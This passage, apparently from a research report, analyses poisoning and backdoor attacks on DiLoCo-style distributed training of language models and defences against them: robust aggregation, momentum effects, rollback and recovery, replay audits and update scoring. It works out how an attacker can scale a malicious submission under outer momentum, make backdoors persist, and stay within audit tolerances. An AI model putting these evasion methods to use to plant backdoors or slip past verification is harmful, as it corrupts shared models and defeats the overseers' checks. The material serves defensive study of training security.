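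This result is compatible with the theory of Allouah and colleagues. Honest workers in the *FUSE* test used all their data at every step, so longer rounds had no gradient noise to average out. Only lasting data differences and curvature remained, and the theory does not guarantee that longer rounds help with either. The fixed learning rate also allowed more drift. The test used a single random seed, so the difference of about one point in worst-case accuracy could be due to chance. The defense it tested also depends on class labels, which ordinary language-model text does not have.

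DiLoCo's gradients are noisy, as in the tests by Allouah and colleagues, which favors longer rounds, but its workers also make substantial progress between synchronizations, as in the *FUSE* test, which favors shorter ones. Neither experiment trained a language model, used AdamW for the local steps or applied outer momentum. A direct test would attack DiLoCo runs at several values of H while keeping γ, the batch size and the total number of steps the same. It would also need an unattacked run at each H, because round length affects the model's quality even without an attack.

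### The limits of eight workers

Theories of robust aggregation often assume many more workers than DiLoCo has. Data and Diggavi's guarantee holds only with a probability that rises with the number of workers. With eight workers, one of them malicious, their formula allows a failure probability of over 99% in every round, so it gives no useful guarantee. Lowering the formula's failure probability to 1% over 128 rounds would take about 11,000 workers.

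The definition based on κ has no such random failure, but κ rises quickly when malicious workers make up a large share of a small group. If κ = b/(k − 2b), a group of eight workers has a κ of 0.17 with one malicious worker, 0.5 with two and 1.5 with three. The table applies these values to the earlier simple model of honest updates, again with g² = 1, σ² = 1,000 and no heterogeneity. It gives the largest error the definition allows, as a percentage of the length of the honest mean.

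| H | 1 malicious worker | 2 malicious workers | 3 malicious workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 158% | 244% |
| 50 | 86% | 139% | 219% |
| 500 | 47% | 79% | 131% |
| 2,000 | 26% | 44% | 74% |

Above 100%, the definition no longer rules out a result pointing opposite to the honest mean. In this model, the server is therefore guaranteed to move in broadly the right direction with two malicious workers at H = 500, but not at H = 50. Real rules have somewhat larger coefficients than the ideal value used here, so their guarantees are weaker.

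Lasting differences between the workers' data remove much of this advantage. With ζ² = 2, the allowed error at H = 2,000 is 61% for one malicious worker and 106% for two, and no number of local steps would bring the second figure below 100%. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* gives a related limit when the workers' differences grow with the gradient. If the average squared difference is B² times the squared length of the mean gradient, b must be less than k/(2 + B²). With eight workers, the limit is three malicious workers when B = 0, two when B² = 1 and one when B² = 2.

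In an open run, the organizer might draw eight participants at random from a larger pool for each round. If 10% of the pool is malicious, there is about a 0.5% chance that at least half of the eight are, and no robust rule can then protect the model. The chance of at least one such draw is about 48% over 128 rounds, and it is practically certain over 64,000. Longer rounds help because the organizer makes fewer draws, but eight participants are still too few. By the formula in Allouah and colleagues, the organizer would need 24 participants per round for 128 rounds, and 36 for 64,000, to have a 99% chance of avoiding a malicious majority throughout the run.

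### Using information from earlier rounds

A server can also compare workers over time. Molodtsov and colleagues point out that rules like the median, the trimmed mean and Krum leave an error that more training does not remove, and that other researchers addressed this by adding momentum for each worker. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* describes a version in which the server keeps the averages. After each round, it updates a vector mᵢ for worker i:

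mᵢ ← βmᵢ + (1 − β) × (worker i's latest submission).

The server then applies the robust rule to these averages instead of the latest submissions. With β = 0.9, averaging eventually reduces the variance of independent noise to about 1/19 of its value in one submission. This makes the honest workers' averages more alike, so an attacker's average must stay closer to them to avoid standing out. The algorithm in that paper uses one gradient per round and no local steps, but the same averaging would work on pseudo-gradients.

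Another rule, centered clipping, uses the previous result as a reference point. It takes the difference between each submission and that point, shortens any difference that exceeds a limit, and adds the average difference to the reference point. One worker out of eight can then move the result away from the reference by at most an eighth of the limit. When rounds are long, the reference is hundreds of steps old, and the limit must be large enough to allow for how much honest workers' submissions have changed since then.

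Allouah and colleagues think methods that rely on a worker's past gradients are impractical on phones because each phone participates too rarely. DiLoCo's workers participate regularly, which avoids that problem, but with H = 500, a run of 64,000 steps still gives the server only 128 submissions from each worker.

Receiving 128 submissions from a worker instead of 64,000 affects detection less than one might expect, because each submission already averages 500 steps. Suppose an attacker adds a small shift in the same direction every round, and the server sums that worker's deviations from the others in that direction. If honest workers' deviations are independent noise, an honest worker's total over 64,000 steps is typically about 253 times the noise of a single step, whether the steps come in 64,000 rounds or 128. In either case, a server that flags any total over three standard deviations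 would miss an accumulated shift of up to about 760 times the single-step noise. The server would also have to know which direction to examine.

This method fails when workers' data differ in lasting ways. An honest worker with an unusual shard deviates in the same direction every round, so its total deviation grows just as an attacker's does. A worker's history is therefore much more informative when shards are assigned at random.

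Long rounds slow the server's response to a worker that begins to misbehave. Molodtsov and colleagues give each worker a trust weight that combines its previous weight with a new score from the current round. If the new score counts for 10%, a worker that starts to receive scores of zero keeps about half of its earlier weight after seven rounds. Seven rounds are seven training steps at H = 1 and 3,500 at H = 500. Their method also immediately excludes any update that fails a test on the server's own data, so the old weight helps only attackers whose updates pass the test. An attacker could build up trust by training honestly for most of the run, then submit a backdoor near the end.

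Storing history also takes memory. With k workers, the algorithm in *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* requires the server to store 2(k + 1) vectors the size of the model. For eight workers and a model with 10 billion weights of 4 bytes each, that is 18 vectors of 40 gigabytes, or 720 gigabytes.

### The cost of collecting individual updates

Whoever applies a robust rule has to see each worker's update separately. But workers usually compute an average by forming a ring, dividing the model into pieces and passing along running totals, so each worker receives sums and never the full set of individual updates. With eight workers and 40-gigabyte updates, each worker receives 2 × 7/8 × 40 = 70 gigabytes per round.

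If there is no central server and every worker applies the robust rule itself, each must receive the other seven updates, which total 280 gigabytes. This would take about seven and a half minutes over a fully used link of 5 gigabits per second, compared with just under two minutes for the ordinary average. Longer rounds spread the transfer time over more steps.

| H | Ordinary average, per step | Every update to every worker, per step |
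|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 GB | 280 GB |
| 30 | 2.3 GB | 9.3 GB |
| 500 | 0.14 GB | 0.56 GB |

At H = 500, an operator can collect every update and still send 125 times less data per step than ordinary data-parallel training with plain averaging. Long rounds therefore make robust aggregation over slow links much more practical, however they affect the spread of honest workers' updates. A central server would reduce each worker's traffic to 40 gigabytes in each direction, but the server would have to receive 320 gigabytes and send the same amount.

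Rules that treat each weight separately can require less data transfer. Each worker could collect one eighth of every submission, compute the median or trimmed mean for those weights and send the result to the others. Each worker would receive 35 gigabytes of submissions and 35 gigabytes of results, the same 70 gigabytes as for an ordinary average. But a malicious worker could report any result for its eighth of the model. The operator could assign each eighth to three workers and accept the version that at least two of them report. This would protect against one malicious worker, provided that everyone sends the same submission to all three, and would raise the total each worker receives to 180 gigabytes.

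## What happens after a malicious update has been averaged in

A robust aggregation rule limits how far a malicious worker can shift the average, but it rarely removes the worker's influence entirely. DiLoCo's outer optimizer keeps applying what remains for many rounds. Meanwhile, the honest workers continue training the altered model and may gradually correct it.

### One contribution in the outer optimizer

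Let δ be the malicious part of the average in one round. If one of eight workers submits a vector D and the server takes a plain average, δ is D/8. The outer optimizer's two calculations, v ← μv + Δ̄ and θ ← θ − η(Δ̄ + μv), are linear, so we can track δ separately from the honest contributions as long as the honest workers do not react to it. With η = 0.7 and μ = 0.9, δ moves the weights by 0.7 × (1 + 0.9)δ = 1.33δ in the round of the attack. After that, its contribution to v shrinks by a tenth each round but continues to move the weights.

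| Rounds after the attack | δ remaining in v | Movement in this round | Total movement | Share of final total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33δ | 1.33δ | 19% |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.57δ | 1.90δ | 27% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.51δ | 2.41δ | 34% |
| 3 | 0.73 | 0.46δ | 2.87δ | 41% |
| 4 | 0.66 | 0.41δ | 3.28δ | 47% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.22δ | 5.02δ | 72% |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.08δ | 6.31δ | 90% |

The movements add up to η/(1 − μ) = 7 times δ, and 81% of that total comes after the round of the attack. Reaching 90% of the total takes 20 more rounds, which is 20 training steps at H = 1, 600 at H = 30 and 10,000 at H = 500.

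Momentum amplifies honest and malicious contributions by the same factor, so an attacker that supplies an eighth of the average also supplies an eighth of the resulting movement. But momentum also carries the malicious contribution into later rounds. Even if the server expels the attacker right after the attack, that contribution moves the weights by another 5.67δ. With plain averaging and η = 1, it would move them only once, by δ.

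### Model replacement with momentum

Under plain averaging with η = 1, an attacker who wants to shift the shared model by a chosen vector has to submit k times that vector. DiLoCo's optimizer immediately moves the weights by 1.33 times the average, so submitting k/1.33 times the vector achieves the shift in the same round. Momentum would then carry the model past the target by 4.3 times the intended shift. An attacker willing to wait needs to submit only k/7 times the vector, because momentum eventually brings the total shift to 7 times the average.

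The table applies this to the earlier example of a backdoor that requires a change of length 100, with eight workers.

| Outer optimizer and goal | Multiplier | Length of the malicious submission |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average, η = 1 | 8 | 800 |
| DiLoCo, target reached in the same round | 6.0 | 602 |
| DiLoCo, target reached over many rounds | 1.14 | 114 |

Honest submissions in that example typically had a length of 229 at H = 50, so a vector of length 114 would not stand out. Amplification can help the attacker even though it also amplifies honest updates, because a backdoor needs a change of a certain size, not a certain share of all movement. A server that limits submissions to length L also has to account for amplification, since one worker can eventually move the model by 7L/k with a single submission.

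The slow version puts the attacker at a disadvantage, because the backdoor has to work in a model that has kept changing. To hit a target precisely, the attacker must also account for the momentum already in v. It can calculate v from the past shared weights if it has followed the run from the start and knows η and μ.

### Undoing the contribution

A server that discovers the malicious update must repair both θ and v, because the update is in both. In the one-weight example, C's submission of −19.5 made the average −3. With DiLoCo's outer optimizer, v becomes −3 and the weight rises from 10 to 13.99. If the server restores the weight to 10 and replaces C with an honest worker that has the same data, but leaves v at −3, the next round ends with the weight at 5.72. If the server also restores v to zero, its value before the attack, the round ends with the weight at 4.015, as it would have without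 the attack.

If the server restores only the weights immediately after the attack, the momentum v will still move them by a further 5.67δ over later rounds. If it restores only v, the weights keep the first 1.33δ of the shift. The server could also set v to zero, but this would discard honest momentum too. If honest updates had been steady, the run would lose about eight rounds of normal progress, or some 4,000 steps at H = 500.

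Another repair is to remove the malicious contribution from both v and the weights. After n further rounds, if honest updates do not counteract it, v contains 0.9ⁿδ and the weights have moved by (7 − 5.67 × 0.9ⁿ)δ. The server subtracts the first amount from v and adds the second back to the weights. This requires a record of the worker's individual submission and is exact only if the server acts before the next round begins. After that, honest workers have trained from the altered weights and may have corrected some of the damage, in which case adding back the full amount would overcorrect.

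Rolling back to an earlier round avoids this problem but discards the honest work done since then. For a model with 10 billion weights of 4 bytes each, saving θ and v takes 80 gigabytes per round. Saving 128 rounds takes about 10 terabytes, while saving all 64,000 steps at H = 1 would take about 5,000. An exact rollback also has to restore each worker's AdamW averages. Using the current averages instead would probably cause only a small error, because they mainly affect the size of the steps.

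Rolling back to an earlier model can fail, in part because the server may not know when the attack began (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022, *FedRecover*). Retraining from scratch without the malicious workers is safe but takes a lot of computation. *FedRecover* repeats the run from a new starting model, but the server estimates most of the honest workers' updates from stored ones. It corrects each stored update for the difference between the old and new weights, using an approximation of the loss's curvature. The workers compute real updates only in the first and last rounds, at regular intervals in between, and when an estimate contains an unusually large value.

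In one test on handwritten digits, a backdoor worked every time before recovery and 1% of the time afterwards. The recovered model was as accurate as one retrained from scratch, and the workers did 88% less computation and communication on average. Cao and colleagues' guarantee assumes a strongly convex loss, and they describe each update as a single gradient. An estimate of the result of 500 AdamW steps would probably be much less accurate. *When Clients Are Orchestrated* (2026) describes a similar scheme that also periodically requests exact updates.

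*Towards Efficient and Certified Recovery from Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) proposes estimating how much the malicious workers influenced each earlier model and returning to the latest model where that influence is below a set threshold. In DiLoCo, the estimate would have to include the outer optimizer's momentum, v, because it may be about to move the weights much further even if they have barely changed so far.

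### How honest training pushes back

If a malicious change raises the honest workers' loss, their next pseudo-gradients point back toward the old weights, and momentum amplifies this correction too. In the one-weight example, two local steps remove 75% of any displacement from a worker's copy. But honest workers' data produce no gradient to reverse some changes, such as one that affects only the model's response to a trigger absent from their data.

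Even then, weight decay, the part of AdamW that shrinks every weight slightly toward zero, partly counteracts the displacement. Douillard and colleagues set it to 0.1, which in the usual form of AdamW shrinks each weight by 0.004% per step at γ = 0.0004, or 2% in 500 steps. The next table gives the total displacement of the shared weights after one malicious contribution, assuming that γ stays constant and all workers are honest after the attack.

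| Rounds after the attack | No opposition | Weight decay only, H = 500 | Strong opposition, as in the one-weight example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33δ | 1.33δ | 1.33δ |
| 1 | 1.90δ | 1.86δ | 0.57δ |
| 2 | 2.41δ | 2.31δ | −0.05δ |
| 5 | 3.65δ | 3.17δ | −0.09δ |
| 10 | 5.02δ | 3.33δ | −0.01δ |
| 20 | 6.31δ | 1.40δ | 0.00δ |

Under strong opposition, the damage is almost gone within two rounds, though momentum then makes the weight overshoot slightly. With weight decay alone, the displacement keeps growing for eight rounds and takes about 19 rounds, or 9,300 steps, to fall to half its peak. At H = 30, weight decay removes only 0.12% per round, so the displacement peaks higher, at about 6δ. It falls to half of that after about 110 rounds, or only 3,400 steps.

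*On Hyperparameters and Backdoor-Resistance in Horizontal Federated Learning* (Lachnit and Karame, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on how honest workers' local training affects backdoors. Lachnit and Karame trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with 100 workers, 10 of them malicious, and drew 10 workers for each round. The attack lasted 200 rounds, and training continued for another 4,000 rounds without it. They measured a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds after the attack for which it still worked more than half the time.

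When honest workers made 20 passes through their data per round instead of 2, the longest lifespan the attackers could achieve fell by over 91% for all four attacks tested. With about 500 images per worker and batches of 64, this is roughly 160 local steps per round instead of 16. Because each round contained ten times as much honest training, a backdoor that survived the same number of local steps as before would last 90% fewer rounds. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from the extra training in each round, not from longer rounds being better at removing a backdoor.

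The extra local training also made the backdoors less effective during the attack, partly because honest updates became larger relative to the malicious ones. The backdoors' best success rates fell by 13 to 62 percentage points, even though the attackers could choose their own settings. Main-task accuracy changed by less than 3 points for three of the attacks and by up to 6.3 points for the fourth.

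Increasing weight decay tenfold also reduced the longest lifespans by 62% to 100%, and increasing the honest clients' learning rate tenfold reduced them by 87% to 100%. A backdoor planted late in a DiLoCo run might therefore last longer, because the learning rate has fallen by then. Lachnit and Karame used ordinary federated averaging, so their results do not include the effects of outer momentum.

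### The absorption study

*The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) treats the fading of backdoors as a defense. It studies how often a model owner needs to check the work of outside trainers if later honest training also wears down backdoors. The owner selects one trainer at a time, and that trainer performs a single step on the shared model. This setting has no averaging of updates, long local rounds or outer momentum, and the paper mentions DiLoCo only as a possible extension.

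Their mathematical model uses two numbers, how many malicious steps are needed to plant a backdoor and how many honest steps in a row it can survive. A malicious step restarts the count of honest steps. In experiments with ResNet-18, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10, they set these numbers at 2 and 27. The backdoor made ResNet-18 misclassify images with a 3 × 3 pixel patch, and they counted it as working if it succeeded at least half the time.

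We can use the paper's formulas to calculate how often such a backdoor would be active in the long run. The result is a range for each share of malicious steps, because it depends on whether an honest step during planting erases the attacker's progress. If one step in eight is malicious, the backdoor is active between 84% and 98% of the time. If one in 100 is, the range is 0.3% to 24%. Fading therefore helps mainly against attackers that stop or participate rarely, and less against a DiLoCo worker that contributes every round.

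Seddik and colleagues tested a harder case in which half of the 100 trainers were malicious. Without checks, the backdoor succeeded 99.52% of the time after 10,000 steps. The owner then checked 10% of steps, with a simulated 90% chance of recognizing a malicious one. When it caught a trainer, it reduced that trainer's selection weight by 20%. The backdoor's success rate fell to 7.20%, with no loss of accuracy on normal images. The checks added about 3% to the running time.

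The reduction is larger than we would expect from the stated settings. If each detection lowers only the caught trainer's weight, we estimate that malicious trainers would still perform about a fifth of the steps at the end, so a run of 28 honest steps would be rare. Either the penalty in the experiment was stronger than the description suggests, or the backdoor was more fragile than the 27-step figure implies. Either way, the experiment supports combining fading with checks and penalties, but not relying on fading alone.

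The study also assumes that attackers do not know when training will end. Otherwise they could wait and poison only the final steps. The end point would be difficult to keep secret in DiLoCo, because workers need to know the learning rate and can tell from a rate falling toward zero that the end is near. Momentum makes a last-minute attack somewhat less effective, since a contribution in the final round moves the weights by only 1.33δ instead of 7δ.

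A backdoor that survives only 27 steps of honest training would fade within a single DiLoCo round after the attacker left. But the attackers in this study planted theirs in two steps, whereas a DiLoCo worker can train a backdoor for hundreds of steps before submitting an update, which may make it harder to remove.

### Backdoors that last

Some backdoors last much longer than others. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a backdoor triggered by a striped wall outlasted one triggered by green cars. They suspect that honest training was more likely to overwrite the green-car backdoor because the honest participants' images were more like the green cars. Text backdoors triggered by common sentences also faded faster than most others.

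Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) turned this observation into an attack called Neurotoxin. The attacker looks at the previous round's update to find the weights that honest training changes most, and trains its backdoor without changing those weights. In a next-word prediction test on Reddit posts, an ordinary backdoor fell below 50% success 11 rounds after the attackers left, while the Neurotoxin version stayed above 50% for 67 rounds. The advantage was largest for common triggers, which honest data would normally overwrite quickly. With a single common word as the trigger, the backdoor's lifespan increased from 32 rounds to 122.

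In *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022), the attacker simulates the honest updates that will follow and chooses a malicious update that should survive them. With 100 malicious contributions out of 20,000, the backdoor still succeeded 60% of the time at the end of training, compared with 20% for a standard attack. Long rounds would make this attack require more computation, because simulating even one future round takes hundreds of local steps. *Enhancing the Effectiveness and Durability of Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) reports a backdoor in an image classifier that remained stable for over 1,000 rounds after the attackers left, despite a defense called FLAME.

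*Neurotoxin* may work less well in DiLoCo. It relies on weights that honest training barely changes. SGD leaves many of these because a few weights account for most of the movement, but AdamW's rescaling leaves fewer. The attacker could still use weights that receive no gradient from the honest data, such as those specific to a word missing from it, and only weight decay would oppose the change.

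### One large contribution or many small ones

If nothing opposes the attacker, a contribution of 20δ in one round eventually has the same effect as 20 contributions of δ. If something does, the timing matters. When weight decay is the only opposition and H = 500, the displacement from a single contribution of 20δ peaks at 69δ eight rounds later and falls to 33δ after 19 rounds. An attacker that contributes δ in each of those 20 rounds ends with a displacement of 54δ. If it continues, the displacement settles at about 50δ, where the honest workers' correction cancels each new contribution.

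A large submission is also easier to block. When Zhang and colleagues limited the length of every update, the standard attack needed at least 40 rounds of participation to reach full success on all triggers. Forty rounds are about 2% of a 64,000-step DiLoCo run at H = 30, but 31% at H = 500. An attacker might need fewer rounds in DiLoCo, since each submission can contain much more local training and momentum amplifies it.

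Repeated malicious contributions are harder to undo because the server has to return to a point before the first one, which may be difficult to identify. The weights also keep moving after the worker is expelled. If the worker has contributed δ for many rounds in a direction that honest training does not oppose, the momentum buffer v contains about 10δ and will move the weights by another 57δ.

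## Checking an update by recomputing it or by testing its effect

An organizer that assigned the training text can repeat a worker's local steps to find out what the worker should have submitted, but this is impossible when the data are private. Another check, which takes less compute, is to apply the submission to a copy of the model and measure whether the loss falls. The number of local steps affects both how much compute these checks take and what an attacker can get past them.

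### How a replay works

1. Before the round, the organizer fixes everything that determines the result: the starting weights, the text and its order, the learning rate, H, and the seeds for any random numbers.
2. The worker takes its H local steps. It submits its pseudo-gradient and a hash of its final weights and AdamW averages. A hash is a short code calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the code, so the worker cannot alter its records later without giving itself away.
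3. The organizer then draws at random which submissions to audit. If workers knew the draw in advance, they could cheat only in the other rounds.
4. An auditor loads the same starting point, takes the same H steps and compares its result with the submission.

*SciCheck* (2026) measures the mismatch as the distance between the replayed and submitted final weights, divided by the distance the replay moved from the start. In the one-weight example, a replay of worker C's round moves the weight from 10 to 7. C's invented pseudo-gradient of −19.5 implies a final weight of 29.5, so the ratio is 22.5/3 = 7.5. An honest submission would have a ratio near zero.

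A replay also catches a worker that swapped its data. When C trained on altered data, it submitted −3, but an auditor using the text the organizer assigned gets 3. A replay would not catch poison that was already in the assigned text, for example on a web page the organizer collected.

The auditor also needs the worker's own AdamW averages, m and s. A worker that could invent these averages could make a correct replay take an enormous first step in any direction. The auditor therefore has to check that the starting averages match the hash from the end of the worker's previous round. The worker could still have falsified them in that round, but an audit of that round would reveal this if the auditor compared the final averages as well as the weights.

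### Rounding differences and the number of steps

Honest replays do not always match exactly, because computers round the result of almost every calculation. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Adding from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 twice and gets 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors (GPUs) split long sums into parts and combine the parts in different orders. *TAO* (2025) notes that even two runs on the same GPU can differ slightly.

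These errors can grow during a round. Suppose each local step adds a rounding error of up to ε. In the one-weight example, every later step halves the earlier errors, so the total never exceeds 2ε. If later steps left earlier errors unchanged, the total could reach 500ε after 500 steps. But in some directions, training amplifies small differences. If each step enlarged earlier errors by 1%, the total could reach 35ε after 30 steps and about 14,400ε after 500. AdamW can also greatly enlarge a tiny difference when a weight's gradients are close to zero, because it divides by √s.

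The auditor must set its tolerance above the largest difference it expects between honest runs, so an attacker can make changes that stay within that tolerance. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) replayed training on ten types of GPU and used the differences to set a limit on the distance between replayed and submitted weights. They then tested an attacker that pushed the model as far as possible toward wrong answers on selected examples without exceeding that limit. The table gives the share of those examples on which the attacker succeeded.

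| Steps between compared states | BERT-large (text) | Qwen3-4B (language model) | ResNet-152 (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 60% |
| 20 | 4% | 7% | 100% |
| 100 | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| 400 | 11% | 31% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 11% | 100% | 100% |

The targets were easy because the researchers chose examples on which the model was almost undecided between two answers. Still, the results show that a simple distance check can become much weaker as rounds get longer.

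Su and colleagues propose comparing gradients instead. The auditor computes the gradient on the same batch at the replayed and the submitted weights, then checks how the differences are distributed over the individual weights. This reduced the attacker's success to 0% at every interval up to 2,000 steps. The check rejected at most 1.1% of honest runs, and that rate occurred when the researchers applied a limit from one dataset to another.

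Relying on the gradient comparison alone would be risky, since Su and colleagues claim only to catch deviations that change the gradient enough. If a malicious worker altered the weights for a rare word that did not occur in the test batch, the two gradients could be nearly identical, though a distance check might detect the change. The experiments also fine-tuned existing models, in several cases updating only a small part of the weights. Training all the weights of a new model for 500 AdamW steps might produce larger differences even when the worker is honest.

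Even a loose replay tolerance would let an attacker hide much less than a comparison between workers would. In the earlier example with σ² = 1,000 and H = 500, an honest pseudo-gradient had a length of 866, and a malicious worker could hide a displacement of about 707 in the spread of honest submissions. If the replay tolerance were 1% of the pseudo-gradient's length (an invented figure), the attacker could hide only about 9. As one of eight workers, the attacker would then need about 92 rounds to plant the backdoor of length 100 under plain averaging, or about 13 with DiLoCo's outer momentum.

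### Making replays exact

An exact replay needs no tolerance at any H. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) achieved exact replay on three types of Nvidia GPU. The trainer computes at higher precision than necessary, rounds the intermediate results, and records its rounding decisions for the auditor to follow. The models were small, with 23 and 117 million parameters. Su and colleagues estimate that this method would require over 1,000 times as much storage as their own.

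Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a 1.6-billion-parameter language model so that anyone can repeat any step bit for bit on Nvidia GPUs, Apple GPUs or a CPU. Their software adds numbers in the same order and generates the same random numbers on all hardware. The order of the training text does not depend on how many machines take part. They argue that approximate checks are not enough, because an attacker can plant a backdoor with only a few training examples.

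Training this way on 48 GPUs was about five times slower than with optimized standard software, and the slowdown would affect every step, whether or not anyone audited it. Calculating a hash took another six seconds per step, or 21% of the total time. A DiLoCo worker could hash its state every 50 steps instead, which at the same speeds would add only about half a percent to the training time.

An auditor with the same hardware and software as the worker may not need such measures, because most training software has a deterministic mode that gives identical results on the same machine. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reports that 2,100 replayed steps matched bit for bit in fine-tuning runs on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. A company that builds identical sites for a DiLoCo run could use exact replay, but an open run with many kinds of hardware could not.

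### What an audit costs and catches

Auditing 5% of worker-rounds takes about 5% of the training compute at any H, because longer rounds mean fewer but larger audits. It catches a single dishonest round with probability 5%, and at least one of twenty dishonest rounds with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The following table applies this to eight workers that each take 64,000 steps. The last two columns use the earlier backdoor of length 100, with plain averaging, σ² = 1,000 and g² = 1. They assume that the attacker keeps every submission at a normal honest length and that replaying a false submission always exposes it.

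| H | Worker-rounds | Audits | Steps replayed | Malicious submissions needed | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512,000 | 25,600 | 25,600 | 25 | 72% |
| 30 | 17,067 | 853 | 25,600 | 5 | 23% |
| 500 | 1,024 | 51 | 25,600 | 1 | 5% |

For the same money, the organizer is much less likely to catch the attacker when rounds are long, because one submission can carry the whole backdoor. Random audits work better against a worker that wants to save computing time, because skipping one round saves little. If the worker faked half of its 128 rounds at H = 500, the organizer would have a 96% chance of catching it.

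A large penalty can make up for a low chance of detection. If we leave out pay and training costs, a worker with a 5% chance of being caught loses on average only if the penalty is more than 19 times its gain from a successful attack. Su and colleagues estimate that a provider doing a small fine-tuning job would need to deposit about $490 if the auditors checked 5% of the work and $2,440 if they checked 1%. For a backdoor in an important model, the gain might far exceed any deposit the organizer could demand.

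Longer rounds reduce some of the overhead of auditing, because the auditor has to load the starting state and check it against the hashes for each audit, however long the round is. When Su and colleagues had a committee audit 5% of their run in one-step intervals, the run and its audits together used 16.5 times the resources of an unaudited run. With 500-step intervals, the figure fell to 1.17 times. In a DiLoCo run with 10 billion weights of 4 bytes each, the two AdamW averages take up 80 gigabytes. An auditor checking 5% of the rounds would download about 68 terabytes of these averages over the run at H = 30 and about 4 terabytes at H = 500.

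Replaying a round on equivalent hardware takes as long as the round itself. Unless the workers wait for the audit, it ends after the next round, when the honest workers have already trained on the altered weights. If the audited worker saved its state at ten points during the round, ten auditors could each replay a tenth of it at the same time.

Saved states also let the organizer check part of every round instead of checking a few rounds in full. Suppose a worker hashes its state every 25 steps, which divides a 500-step round into 20 segments, and the organizer replays one random segment per round. The organizer still recomputes 5% of the training, but a worker that trained on the wrong data throughout the round would now always fail the check. However, an attacker could prepare its change in advance and insert it in a single segment, and the organizer would still catch that only 5% of the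 time.

### Finding the disputed step

If a worker and an auditor disagree about a round, either of them could be wrong or lying. A referee can settle the dispute without replaying all 500 steps. Both sides hash their state after every step, and the referee compares their hashes for step 250. If the hashes match, the disagreement began later. Otherwise, it began at or before step 250. Each comparison halves the range, so the referee needs about nine to find the first disputed step, which it then recomputes.

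The 500 hashes take up about 16 kilobytes at 32 bytes each, but the referee also needs the full state just before the disputed step. For the model with 10 billion weights, the weights and AdamW averages together take up 120 gigabytes.

| States saved during a 500-step round | Storage per worker | Most steps to repeat before the disputed one |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 60 TB | 0 |
| Every 10 steps | 6 TB | 9 |
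| Every 50 steps | 1.2 TB | 49 |
| Only at the start | 0.12 TB | 499 |

Saving the state every 50 steps seems a reasonable compromise, and the worker can delete its files once the audit period ends. A small test in *ReplayAudit* shows the same trade-off. The trainer saved its state every five steps, so to check a particular step, the auditor also had to repeat the steps since the last saved state. The auditor found a planted falsification in a 100-step run after replaying 34 steps, which took 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training.

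Comparing hashes works only if the replay is exact. Ordinary rounding differences would probably make the hashes differ from the first step, even if both sides were honest. The referee would then have to compare the states themselves within a tolerance, and each side might have to send more than a terabyte for nine comparisons.

### Random validators at every step

*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2022) describes a system in which workers audit one another. It uses ordinary data-parallel training on data that every worker can access. Before the workers average their gradients, each publishes a hash of its gradient. After the step, a joint random draw that no worker can predict selects one or more validators. Each validator recomputes another worker's gradient instead of computing a new one.

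A validator that finds a mismatch accuses the worker it checked. All the workers then recompute the disputed gradient and ban the accused if it cheated, or the accuser if it did not. Meanwhile, centered clipping limits the damage from any one step.

Gorbunov and colleagues tested the system on an image classifier with 16 workers, 7 of which were malicious and began attacking at step 1,000. The system usually banned all 7 within 150 steps. One validator per step was enough against every attack except the one from *A Little Is Enough*, which required two validators, an eighth of the available compute. They also pretrained a small language model, ALBERT-large, with 7 malicious workers out of 16 and one validator. Some attacks raised the loss sharply, but the model recovered much faster than if training had restarted from scratch.

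With one validator per step, we estimate that honest validators would need about 37 steps on average to catch all seven attackers. If DiLoCo workers drew one validator per round, they would still need about 37 rounds. That is about 1,100 local steps at H = 30, but 18,500 at H = 500, which is 29% of a 64,000-step run. The attackers could submit the same number of false updates before being banned in either case, but at H = 500 each update could contain much more training toward a backdoor.

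### Testing the effect of an update

Replay is impossible if participants choose their own training settings, as they could in the open run that produced Covenant-72B. That run used a system called Gauntlet, which Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*. A validator applies a submitted pseudo-gradient Δ to the shared weights θ and calculates

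score = (loss at θ) − (loss at θ − βΔ),

where β sets the size of the trial step. A positive score means that the update improved the model on the validator's text. In the one-weight example, suppose that the best value for the validator's data is 4 and β = 1. The loss at the starting weight of 10 is 18.

| Submission | Weight after the trial step | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker A, honest (6) | 4 | 0 | 18 |
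| Worker C, honest (3) | 7 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Worker C, poisoned data (−3) | 13 | 40.5 | −22.5 |
| Worker C, invented value (−19.5) | 29.5 | 325.1 | −307.1 |

The test detects both of C's attacks without repeating any local steps. It also scores C lower than A when both are honest, because C's data differ more from the validator's.

Scores vary a lot from one round to the next, so Gauntlet ranks the participants it tests in each round and uses the rankings to update a long-term rating, like a chess rating. To discourage copying, it assigns each participant its own text and tests whether the update improves the model more on that text than on other text. A copied update would usually show no such difference. Other quick checks catch submissions that are late, badly formatted or based on outdated weights.

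In the first Gauntlet run, which trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the system averaged the updates of the 15 highest-scoring participants in each round. The validators could test only five updates per round, so at least ten of the 15 were included because of earlier results. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a participant could therefore submit one harmful update before its rating fell. To limit the damage, they scaled all the updates to the same length.

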